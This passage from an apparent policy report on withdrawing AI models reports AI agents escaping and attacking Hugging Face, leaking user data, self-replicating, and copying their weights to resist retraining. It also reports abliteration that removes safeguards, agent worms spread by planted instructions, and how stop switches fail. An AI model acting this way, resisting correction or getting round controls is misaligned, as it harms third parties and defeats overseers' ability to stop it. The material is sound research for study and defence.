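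The model therefore kept running for roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes after it first got through, and detection took only 12 of those minutes. By the arithmetic in the previous section, faster detection is worth spending on only if the operator has a good switch, and here the switch failed even though detection worked. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI then stopped running its most capable models and paused their training, for the second time in less than three months.

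By November OpenAI had a new system, Control Room, for stopping research jobs. According to the company's *Control Room*, the model's output halts no more than 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the system works. The monitoring system tells Control Room which job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the machines running the model check whether the job still has permission, and refuse the request if it doesn't. The delay arises because those machines keep a temporary store of permissions, which takes a moment to update. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

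If someone had decided to stop the September run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, a 35-second switch would have ended it about 16 minutes after the first question instead of about 160. But the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide. If the person on duty first spends two hours trying to reach a manager, the run lasts two hours longer. OpenAI's monitors can also pause a job automatically when the risk looks high enough, which removes that wait but will sometimes halt harmless work.

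All these times are for research jobs. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that its public services have a more centralised design and that it can already take a deployment down. This is a claimed ability with no measured time attached, and the September incident shows that a stop can fail when somebody needs it.

Control Room also refuses every request if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. This is a sensible default for research, where a team loses some hours of work to a false stop. In a public service with the same default, a fault in the control system could cut off every customer at once, including any hospital that uses the model.

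### What remains after the servers stop

OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 did not undo the flattering advice GPT-4o had already given. A company whose engineers wrote a program with Fable 5 on 10 June could still run it on 13 June, with any mistakes it contained.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play over 4,700 invented people in them, who chatted with at least 25,000 users during two weeks of April 2026. When Anthropic banned the accounts, Claude stopped writing the invented people's messages, but the studio still had the apps and could connect them to another company's model. To estimate this part of the residue, an assessor can ask which products contain something the model made earlier and which call the model each time they run, since the latter stop when the model is withdrawn.

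An AI agent's actions in the outside world can take months to trace. OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that a large group of its research agents was attacking the AI company Hugging Face, and moved to shut them down. Kahn reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including some in which agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. According to TechSpot, an agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website in June, but the authorities there didn't hear about it until September.

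A model's abilities can also outlast it through distillation. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report counts the exchanges (each a request and its answer) that it attributes to Chinese companies collecting material to train their own models.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
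| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Blocking accounts did little to stop it, because when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic says the answers helped train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Alibaba's Qwen models.

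It is less certain how much Qwen gained. The 151 million figure measures traffic that Anthropic can observe on its own servers, not improvement in another company's model. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Still, even if Anthropic had blocked 99 per cent of Alibaba's requests, about 1.5 million exchanges would have got through, compared with the 1,000 examples that some researchers needed. The comparison is rough because a small set of examples may pass on one skill rather than a wide range. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected.

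The original's safeguards also do not carry over to the copy when another laboratory distils the model. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Withdrawing the original could therefore leave a copy without safeguards in use.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably left little of this kind behind, because Anthropic suspended them after three days and had offered Mythos only to selected organisations. Anthropic reports one attempt to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills, by Zhipu, which gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Besides sparing customers, early withdrawal gives competitors less time to collect a model's answers.

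Switching off a model may come too late once others hold transcripts of its conversations, because they can train a new model on them long after the original has gone offline. The Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them through intermediary services that logged their users' exchanges. If a buyer trains a model on such transcripts and publishes its weights, abilities from a level 1 deployment become available at level 4.

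## Models whose weights are public

Publishing a model's weights puts it at level 4 of the scale, because most copies belong to people whom nobody can identify or compel to delete them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that once the public can download a model, a "wholesale rollback" of the existing copies is impossible. Several developers have tried to withdraw models despite this. Hosting sites, cloud companies and governments can still stop some of the use.

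### How copies spread

Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer can no longer block that user, read their requests or force an update on their copy. Developers sometimes publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can easily disable them. They also note that OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o after a bad update but can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. At that rate, people would have downloaded it about 400,000 times in the four days OpenAI needed to roll back GPT-4o.

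The developer still controls the official download page, where it can post a warning or replace the file for later visitors. It has no such control over mirrors, which are copies on other sites. Some people now make mirrors to defeat takedowns. Pirate Face distributes models through BitTorrent, which lets users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy to delete. *LibreAGI* (2026), a Korean-language post, describes a members-only archive that works in the same way. Members earn credit for sharing files, at four times the basic rate when only one copy of a model exists. On 30 November 2026, the archive's public catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of which were models without their safeguards. All the originals were still on Hugging Face the next day, so members had saved these models without waiting for a takedown.

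Compression makes a model's file smaller by storing each weight less precisely. In *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report*, lvwerra (2026) describes a model that keeps about 90 per cent of its performance with 1.125 bits per weight. At that precision, 27 billion weights take up about 3.8 gigabytes instead of the usual 54. The model then fits on an ordinary laptop, so the user doesn't need a cloud company that could refuse service. A compressed file also has a different digital fingerprint from the original, so a host that searches for exact copies will miss it. The same report lists about 1.8 million downloads for compressed versions of Ornith and about 2 million for those of Qwythos.

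Once people alter the weights, the developer also loses its influence over how the model behaves. One popular method, "abliteration", builds on a 2024 discovery that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much more willing to answer. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they train it further for their own purposes, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*.

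People can also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two or more. Merging makes it hard to tell which models descend from which, so the developer of a faulty model may not know which other models have inherited the fault. Casper and colleagues say that methods for tracing a model's ancestry have mostly assumed a single parent. The family trees are already large, with 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models according to baeke.info (2026).

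When a company builds a model into its own product, the model's developer loses contact with the people who use it, who may not know the model is there. One example on the same site is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software compare pieces of text. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 7 million a day, and most of these must come from programs that fetch it automatically. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. Recalling an old model could therefore affect far more software than recalling the latest release.

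### Attempts to take weights back

The fastest of these attempts involved WizardLM-2, a language model that Microsoft researchers published on 15 April 2024 and Microsoft deleted from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The next day the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, in a statement that Android Authority reproduces. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. One copy, *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (alpindale, 2024), was still online in July 2026.

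At least one business also kept offering the model after Microsoft withdrew it. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the hosting company OctoAI still invited readers to try it. Microsoft withdrew its model sooner after release than Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, which had been public for three days, but only Fable 5 became unavailable.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. In early March somebody leaked them by posting a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the torrent kept circulating, and within weeks programmers were running compressed versions on laptops. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for public download. Weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may be unable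 to keep out the best-resourced attackers.

In late August 2024, Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator. Programs that downloaded the model from that page stopped working until their owners switched them to a copy that other users kept on Hugging Face. In early September 2025, Microsoft disabled its public repository for VibeVoice, a speech generator it had released the month before, because people were using it in ways the company had not intended. Users had already copied the code and weights, and they kept both available.

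Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face, rather than the developer, took down an altered version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber" use. This did little to restrict access to the model's abilities, because the same uploader's other altered version of GLM-5.3 stayed on the site, as did similar models from other people. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed only one. Anthropic had found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and, in a separate test with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request.

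These cases probably make takedowns look less effective than they usually are, because people rush to save a famous model, while nobody reports it when an author deletes an obscure model that no one else has kept. None of the companies is known to have taken individual holders to court, so the cases are little evidence of what a determined legal campaign could do. But many people will keep a model that many people want to misuse, so deletion is least likely to work on the models that most need to be withdrawn.

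Nobody appears to have measured how much people used any of these models before and after its takedown. Download counts from the original page are inadequate because they fall to zero when the page disappears, even if every user moves to a copy. A useful study would track downloads of the known copies and requests to commercial hosts for several months before and after the deletion, though it would still miss people who run the model privately.

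### Who can still stop some of the use

When a hosting site deletes a model's files, it stops new downloads and can interrupt programs that fetch the model each time they start, as happened in the Stable Diffusion case. To delete every version, the site has to find them all and decide which ones break its rules. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems, but a model without safeguards may have been made for some other purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose tool Heretic removes safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

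Cloud companies have more power over large models, since few people own machines that can run them. A cloud company can remove a model from the services it sells, which would quickly affect many business users. But some customers rent an empty machine and install the model themselves, and the company may not know which model they are running. OctoAI's response to Microsoft suggests that providers may also see no reason to give up a model that customers want.

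Licence terms influence companies that worry about lawsuits, but they may not stop others. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence leaves developers even less to enforce, because it is explicitly irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. Licence information can also get lost when models are copied. The LibreAGI catalogue lists four compressed Qwen models under Apache 2.0, although according to their original pages the base model's own licence applies.

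Export controls work poorly on a file that is already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a US rule of January 2025 covered some closed weights but exempted published ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The most likely ones are download sites and cloud companies, because a government can find and fine them. Just Security objects that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which defeats the purpose of open access, and would do little about misuse at home.

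The US government also has little control over many of the developers. Chinese models account for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). This may be why the US debate has turned to the companies that distribute the models. Lawfare describes pressure to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Such measures could make a model much harder to get in the United States, but people elsewhere could still use it.

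Provenance tracing, by identifying marks or by comparing models, could help a hosting site find altered versions of a model, but it doesn't stop anything by itself. Casper and colleagues report that common marks can become undetectable after compression, further training or merging. Mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and someone hiding a model's origin can make each comparison less reliable. Tracing also can't find a copy that its owner keeps private.

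The table gives rough judgements of how much existing use each measure could stop within a year. The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Measure | Small model that runs on a laptop | Large model that usually needs rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites delete the files | under 10% | under 10% |
| Major cloud companies refuse to run it | under 10% | 40 to 70% |
| The developer enforces its licence | 5 to 15% | 20 to 40% |
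| One large country imposes export controls or sanctions | under 10% | 10 to 40% |
| Tracing, without any other measure | none | none |

Size therefore greatly affects how far a model can be withdrawn. Suppose the cloud companies cooperate and half the use of a large model never stops, while the other half declines with a time constant of 30 days. The exposure formula then gives about 198 days in the year after the order, within the range for level 3. The small model stays near the 332 days calculated earlier for public weights. The large model's lower figure is fair for a fault that harms its own users, such as bad accounting advice, but the model still belongs at level 4 for deliberate misuse.

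### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Since nobody can recall the weights, some researchers try to make sure that the copies can do less harm. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or suppress what it knows, but anyone with the weights can reverse this by training it a little more. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a different approach in *Deep Ignorance*: they kept the dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learned it. (This is Kyle O'Brien, not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment corrections*.)

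The team focused on biology that might help someone make a weapon, and tested the models' knowledge of it with harmless questions on related subjects. It trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on the full data for comparison. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, which were 8.42 per cent of documents in the main training phase and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. A milder version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

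On the harder of two tests, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous biology. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. It then attacked the models by training them on the kind of text it had filtered out. They resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of this training, covering about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of them but did not bring back the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

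Still, 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. The team's own attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Assuming each chip rents for $4 an hour, the whole attack costs about $136, and a few thousand more steps would add little. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training material may be harder to get than computing. The biology dataset and tests they used, together with similar sets for other subjects, had cost their creators over $200,000. A state laboratory could afford that, and it might already have the expertise.

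Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it is given. When the team supplied a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information. This weakness matters for agents that search the web, although the team notes that a person with the same search tool could look up the answer directly.

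Filtering is best suited to precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has not reliably prevented general tendencies such as abusive language, and it may fit hacking poorly because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The experiments used multiple-choice tests on fairly small models without chat training, so they don't show how well filtering would work on a leading model. Casper and colleagues cite another study that found a form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. When filtering works, it can reduce the harm that surviving copies do, but it does not make a model easier to withdraw.

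Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems with managing the risks of open-weight models, in five groups.

| Area | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | which harms filtering prevents; how to filter across languages and at larger scale; when dangerous abilities arise from harmless data |
| Resistance to tampering | how to remove knowledge so that further training can't restore it; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful information that it retrieves |
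| Tests of tampering | how to build rigorous common tests; which alterations to include; how to find the strongest attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Partial release | how to protect the part of a model that stays with the developer; how to make split models fast and cheap enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
| Tracing | how to make identifying marks durable; how to infer ancestry at scale; how to prove affordably how someone trained a model |

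Partial release is the only area on this list that could preserve an off-switch. A developer could give users most of a model but keep some of its layers on a server, so that users' copies stop working if the developer shuts the server down. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and constant communication with the server slows the model down. A hardware lock would make the model run only on approved machines, which many users don't have. Casper and colleagues note that none of these methods counts as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently.

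Developers report little work on any of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Only the gpt-oss documents described tests of what happens when someone retrains the model to cause harm. None of the documents mentioned tamper-resistant training or tracing. Some companies may do such work without reporting it, but then outsiders can't judge how hard a model would be to misuse after release.

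### Permanence as protection for users

Many supporters of open weights consider permanence an advantage. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers had no say, but a company running its own copy of an open model would have kept working. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Anthropic had made much the same case against government interference in June, yet was the only major AI laboratory not to sign an industry letter supporting open weights. Microsoft's published version of the letter (2026) says that open weights give Americans more control over technology they rely on. The signatories have commercial reasons to support open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models and is buying Hugging Face. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the same concern exists outside the United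 States. Hugging Face (2026) notes that governments can run open models on domestic hardware and so depend less on foreign cloud companies.

Hugging Face needed this independence in July 2026, when it was investigating an attack that turned out to come from OpenAI's research agents. Its staff first gave records of the attack to hosted models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. In an account quoted by Simon Willison, the company says that it then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which helped it work out what had happened. The hosted models were still available for other work, but as with a withdrawn model, another company decided what the investigators could use.

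Permanence also helps science, because checking an experiment requires the model that the original researchers used, and a hosted model may have changed or gone offline by then. With an open model, two laboratories can compare fingerprints to confirm that they have the same file. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the difference. Independent researchers can also look inside an open model for flaws, which they could not do through a chat window.

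Public weights protect users from a model's withdrawal less than the slogans suggest. A school gains little from owning the file of a very large model if it can't afford the machines to run it, and a cloud company can end a rental as easily as Anthropic can suspend an account. A rare model can be lost if nobody has saved it. But a popular model that runs on the user's own equipment is largely protected, because neither the developer nor a government can switch it off remotely.

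Safety fixes for an open model may never reach the people who need them. The host of a closed model can repair it for everyone at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people adopt it. Bengio and colleagues add that companies that build on an open model inherit its flaws. If a flaw lets attackers take control of an assistant, for instance, each company has to learn about it, install the new version and test its product again. Some won't do this, and others will have gone out of business while their customers still use the software.

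Compulsory updates have their own risks. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model worse for everyone at once, and users had to wait for OpenAI to reverse it. Someone with a downloaded model could have compared the two versions and kept the old one. There is a good case for letting people decide whether to update when a fault mainly affects the person running the model, provided that the developer publishes a clear warning and a repaired version. For example, a novelist who keeps an outdated model because they prefer its style harms no one else.

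That reasoning fails when other people bear the harm. A criminal who uses a model to write ransomware won't install a version that refuses to help, and the victims never agreed to the risk. A careless business can also harm its customers by keeping a model that leaks their data. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would give society time to prepare for dangers from AI systems themselves, but that misuse by people is more troubling. Six months may be enough to repair many software flaws, but once the open model is out, nobody can withdraw it from people who want to misuse it.

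The permanence of published weights is a reason to treat models differently according to what they can do, but it doesn't require a ban on open weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls such a ban "a terrible idea" but says that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Permanence mostly protects users when the model translates text, but it also protects attackers when the model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. Any safeguard for the second kind of model has to be in place before the first download.

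## Computer worms and AI agents that copy themselves

Published weights spread only when people copy them. A self-propagating agent makes its own copies, which puts it at level 5 of the scale.

Anything that copies itself dies out only if people remove copies faster than it makes them. Suppose each copy makes new ones at an average rate b, and people remove each copy at an average rate c. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after time t is

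N(t) = N₀ × exp((b − c) × t).

The number of copies grows if b is larger than c and falls if b is smaller. Defenders rarely know b, but they can often estimate D, the time the number takes to double when nobody interferes. Since b is about 0.69/D, each copy makes a new one every 1.44 × D on average. To shrink the population, defenders have to remove copies within that time, on average. They can also lower b by repairing vulnerable machines the program hasn't reached yet. If they repair half of them, each copy finds new machines to infect about half as often.

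### Slammer: 75,000 machines in minutes

A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another over a network without anyone's help. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that rate, going from one machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, or about 2.3 minutes. To make Slammer shrink, defenders would have had to clean infected machines within about 12 seconds on average.

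The measured spread was somewhat slower because, after about three minutes, the worm's traffic had begun to clog the networks it was using. The worm still reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour and consider this a minimum.

The simple formula is therefore wrong by several minutes, but this made no difference to defenders. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then almost every vulnerable machine had the worm. Blocking reduced the load on networks without limiting the spread. It also caused unusually little disruption, because Slammer used a channel that few important services needed. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), blocking a worm that used ordinary web traffic could have done more harm than the worm itself.

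Microsoft had released a patch about six months before Slammer spread. If more owners had installed it, halving the number of vulnerable machines, infections would have doubled about every 17 seconds, and Slammer could still have reached 37,500 machines in under five minutes. Slammer carried no code meant to do damage, but its traffic put cash machines out of action and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle.

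### Morris, Welchia, Conficker and WannaCry

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released the first famous internet worm in November 1988, then tried to stop it and failed. It infected the same machines again and again, much faster than he expected, until they were too slow to use. A US appeals court later recounted that Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the worm had so clogged the network they were using that the message arrived too late. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* says the disaster showed that the internet needed security rules and laws.

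Releasing a second worm to remove the first is tempting, because it spreads as fast as the problem does. In August 2003 somebody tried this with Welchia, which entered Windows machines through the same flaw as a worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's repair. Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that it overloaded networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet and Air Canada's check-in system. Its author apparently meant well and had programmed it to delete itself the following year, but none of the affected organisations had agreed to the cure or could switch it off centrally. (Biologists have proposed a similar remedy for gene drives, in which a second drive overwrites the first.)

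The Conficker worm shows how slowly people clean up infected machines, even after defenders have taken control from the attackers. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Two months later, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. Infected machines checked a changing list of domain names every day for instructions, so a group of companies and researchers took control of those names. This cut most machines off from the attackers and gave the defenders a daily record of infections. But in March 2009, small mistakes by the group let the attackers update part of their network.

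Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used this record in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* to follow the clean-up in 62 countries. In the typical country, infections kept rising until about the end of 2010, then fell by 37 per cent a year. Nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years after the defenders took over the domain names. A fall of 37 per cent a year corresponds to an average cleaning time of about 2.1 years. The exposure formula from earlier then gives about 291 days in the first year of decline, assuming no copies were permanently out of reach. That is level 4, so Conficker remained very hard to withdraw even after it had stopped growing.

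Several countries had set up national centres to tell people about infections and help remove them, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that those countries cleaned up Conficker faster. Internet providers may have decided that a worm without an owner wasn't worth the trouble. That was probably a mistake, because 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6 per cent when the team compared the records day by day.

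The WannaCry worm had a stop signal, apparently an unintended one. In May 2017 it encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of machines and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Before attacking, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered, and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the name to study the worm, and the spread collapsed. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, say this halted the attack after seven hours. They estimate the damage at about $1 billion and think a worst-case version could have caused something like $100 billion.

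The signal could not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted. It also didn't protect machines that couldn't reach the domain, such as those on factory networks without an internet connection. Hutchins and others had to keep the domain online while attackers tried to take it down. Altered versions without a working check soon appeared, and one of them stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in August 2018, more than a year after the original outbreak.

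### An AI worm on a test network

Each of these worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so an owner who repaired the flaws it exploited was safe from it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine. It uses an unaltered open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single specialised chip.

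The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it took full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, without human direction. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first. Only 44 per cent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but when one copy failed, others tried again. Owners can't rely on the model's knowledge being out of date, because the worm also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws became public after the model's training had ended, using published descriptions of those flaws.

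The worm went from 1 machine to 21.4 in 168 hours, counting the machine it started from. It doubled 4.4 times, or about once every 38 hours, so defenders would have to clean the average machine in under about 55 hours to keep the number of infected machines from growing.

| Worm | Doubling time | Average cleaning time needed to shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | under 12 seconds |
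| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | under 53 minutes |
| Experimental AI worm (2026) | about 38 hours | under about 55 hours |

The last row is much less reliable than the others because the growth formula assumes a constant percentage increase. Guan and colleagues describe the growth as "initially linear", meaning that the worm added roughly the same number of machines each day. They report that it took about five days to reach half the network. Over that period, the average doubling time is 29 hours and the cleaning time needed is 42 hours. If the worm added a steady 3.3 machines a day, cleaning each one after 55 hours would not eliminate it, and the infection would settle at seven or eight machines.

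The test network had only 33 machines, so the worm soon ran short of easy targets, which lengthened the average doubling time. Other conditions helped the worm spread. The team had planted at least one flaw in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or monitoring. A well-run company network would slow the worm down or stop it. The copies also shared a pool of chips outside the test network, which may have made them faster than a worm that relies on the machines it captures. In a separate test on machines with their own chips, full installation succeeded in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts.

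Even so, a 55-hour target is hard to meet. A 2024 security industry report put the median time for an organisation to detect an intrusion at ten days. At the worm's average pace, each copy would make four more in that time.

Nobody can stop this worm centrally, because no company runs the model for it. A captured machine with a suitable chip runs the model for others that lack one, and if that machine goes offline, they switch to another. Surviving copies can also reinfect cleaned machines. But only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having suitable chips, so a defender who isolated all five at once would leave the other copies without a model.

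A stop signal like WannaCry's would be unreliable here. The worm changed its own code several times after failed attempts, so it might also remove the check for that signal. Guan and colleagues therefore put all the safeguards in systems outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter them.

### Copying the model itself

An agent that copies its weights to another machine needs nothing from its original host once the copy is running. Researchers at Fudan University showed in 2025 that an open-weight model could copy itself in 70 per cent of attempts if they gave it access to the second machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Palisade Research, describes a harder test in which the agent first had to break into the second machine. An attempt counted as a success if the copied model answered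 requests on its new machine.

| Model controlling the attempt | Weights copied | Successes, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
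| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the team had them copy an open model instead. If such an agent escaped, its developer could still cut off its access to the Claude or GPT model, but could not shut down the open model it had installed elsewhere. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

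In one demonstration, the team gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the team ended the experiment. OpenAI took about as long to stop the test model that got online in September 2026.

For such an agent to keep its numbers up, each copy has to produce at least one more before somebody removes it. For the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first machine to 6 per cent on the third. At 6 per cent, a copy has to find about 17 suitable machines, on average, to produce one new copy, and refusals would raise that number. The agent therefore can't be assumed to double every hour. A suitable machine needs a powerful chip, enough storage and a flaw the agent can use. In the experiment,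 the team supplied the target's address, and each target had one easy flaw and no defences. Air and colleagues expect finding such machines to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Agents can also spread instructions instead of weights, which requires far less from the machines they reach. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal AI agents that has over 40,000 active installations. In 2,250 trials on an isolated network, 63 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and infections passed through as many as five agents in succession. The instructions sit in the agent's configuration files, so restarting the agent doesn't remove them. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which separates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. But in the public configurations the team examined, almost nobody used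 the controls that would have worked. If an infected agent relies on a hosted model, the provider can also refuse its requests, so this kind of infection is easier to withdraw than one that carries its own weights.

Later AI worms may not need powerful machines. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers described a program that divided itself among 15 Android television boxes, using a little of each one's computing power. Owners rarely update such devices or watch them for intrusions. If a program can run this way, cutting it off from data centres won't stop it, and cleanup might be as slow and incomplete as it was for Conficker.

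An agent that copies its weights file produces an identical file, which defenders can search for. The models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) instead reproduce by training their successors, so parent and offspring can differ, which could make copies harder to recognise. Most of the paper's experiments use models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, thousands of times smaller than those in Palisade's tests. The experiments offer no evidence about how fast anything could spread.

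### How close this is outside the laboratory

All of these AI programs ran in controlled tests, whereas ordinary worms have circulated for decades. Mousicos reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described AI worms as "months away", which suggests that the company knew of none in circulation. AI agents have escaped and attacked other organisations, as OpenAI's did in July, but the accounts cited earlier contain no mention of an agent copying its weights to outside machines.

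An agent that can copy itself may not try to. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to 2025, although the measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. Other researchers have provoked attempts. In one test, more than half the models tried to copy themselves when their work came under pressure. In another, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after extra training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests.

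ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a more recent case that needed less prompting. Several agents on one virtual machine had each been told to convert the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Within four hours they had written self-replicating programs to attack one another, though nobody had asked for them. These programs were ordinary malware, not copies of the models, but a developer who stopped the agents would still have had to find and delete the malware.

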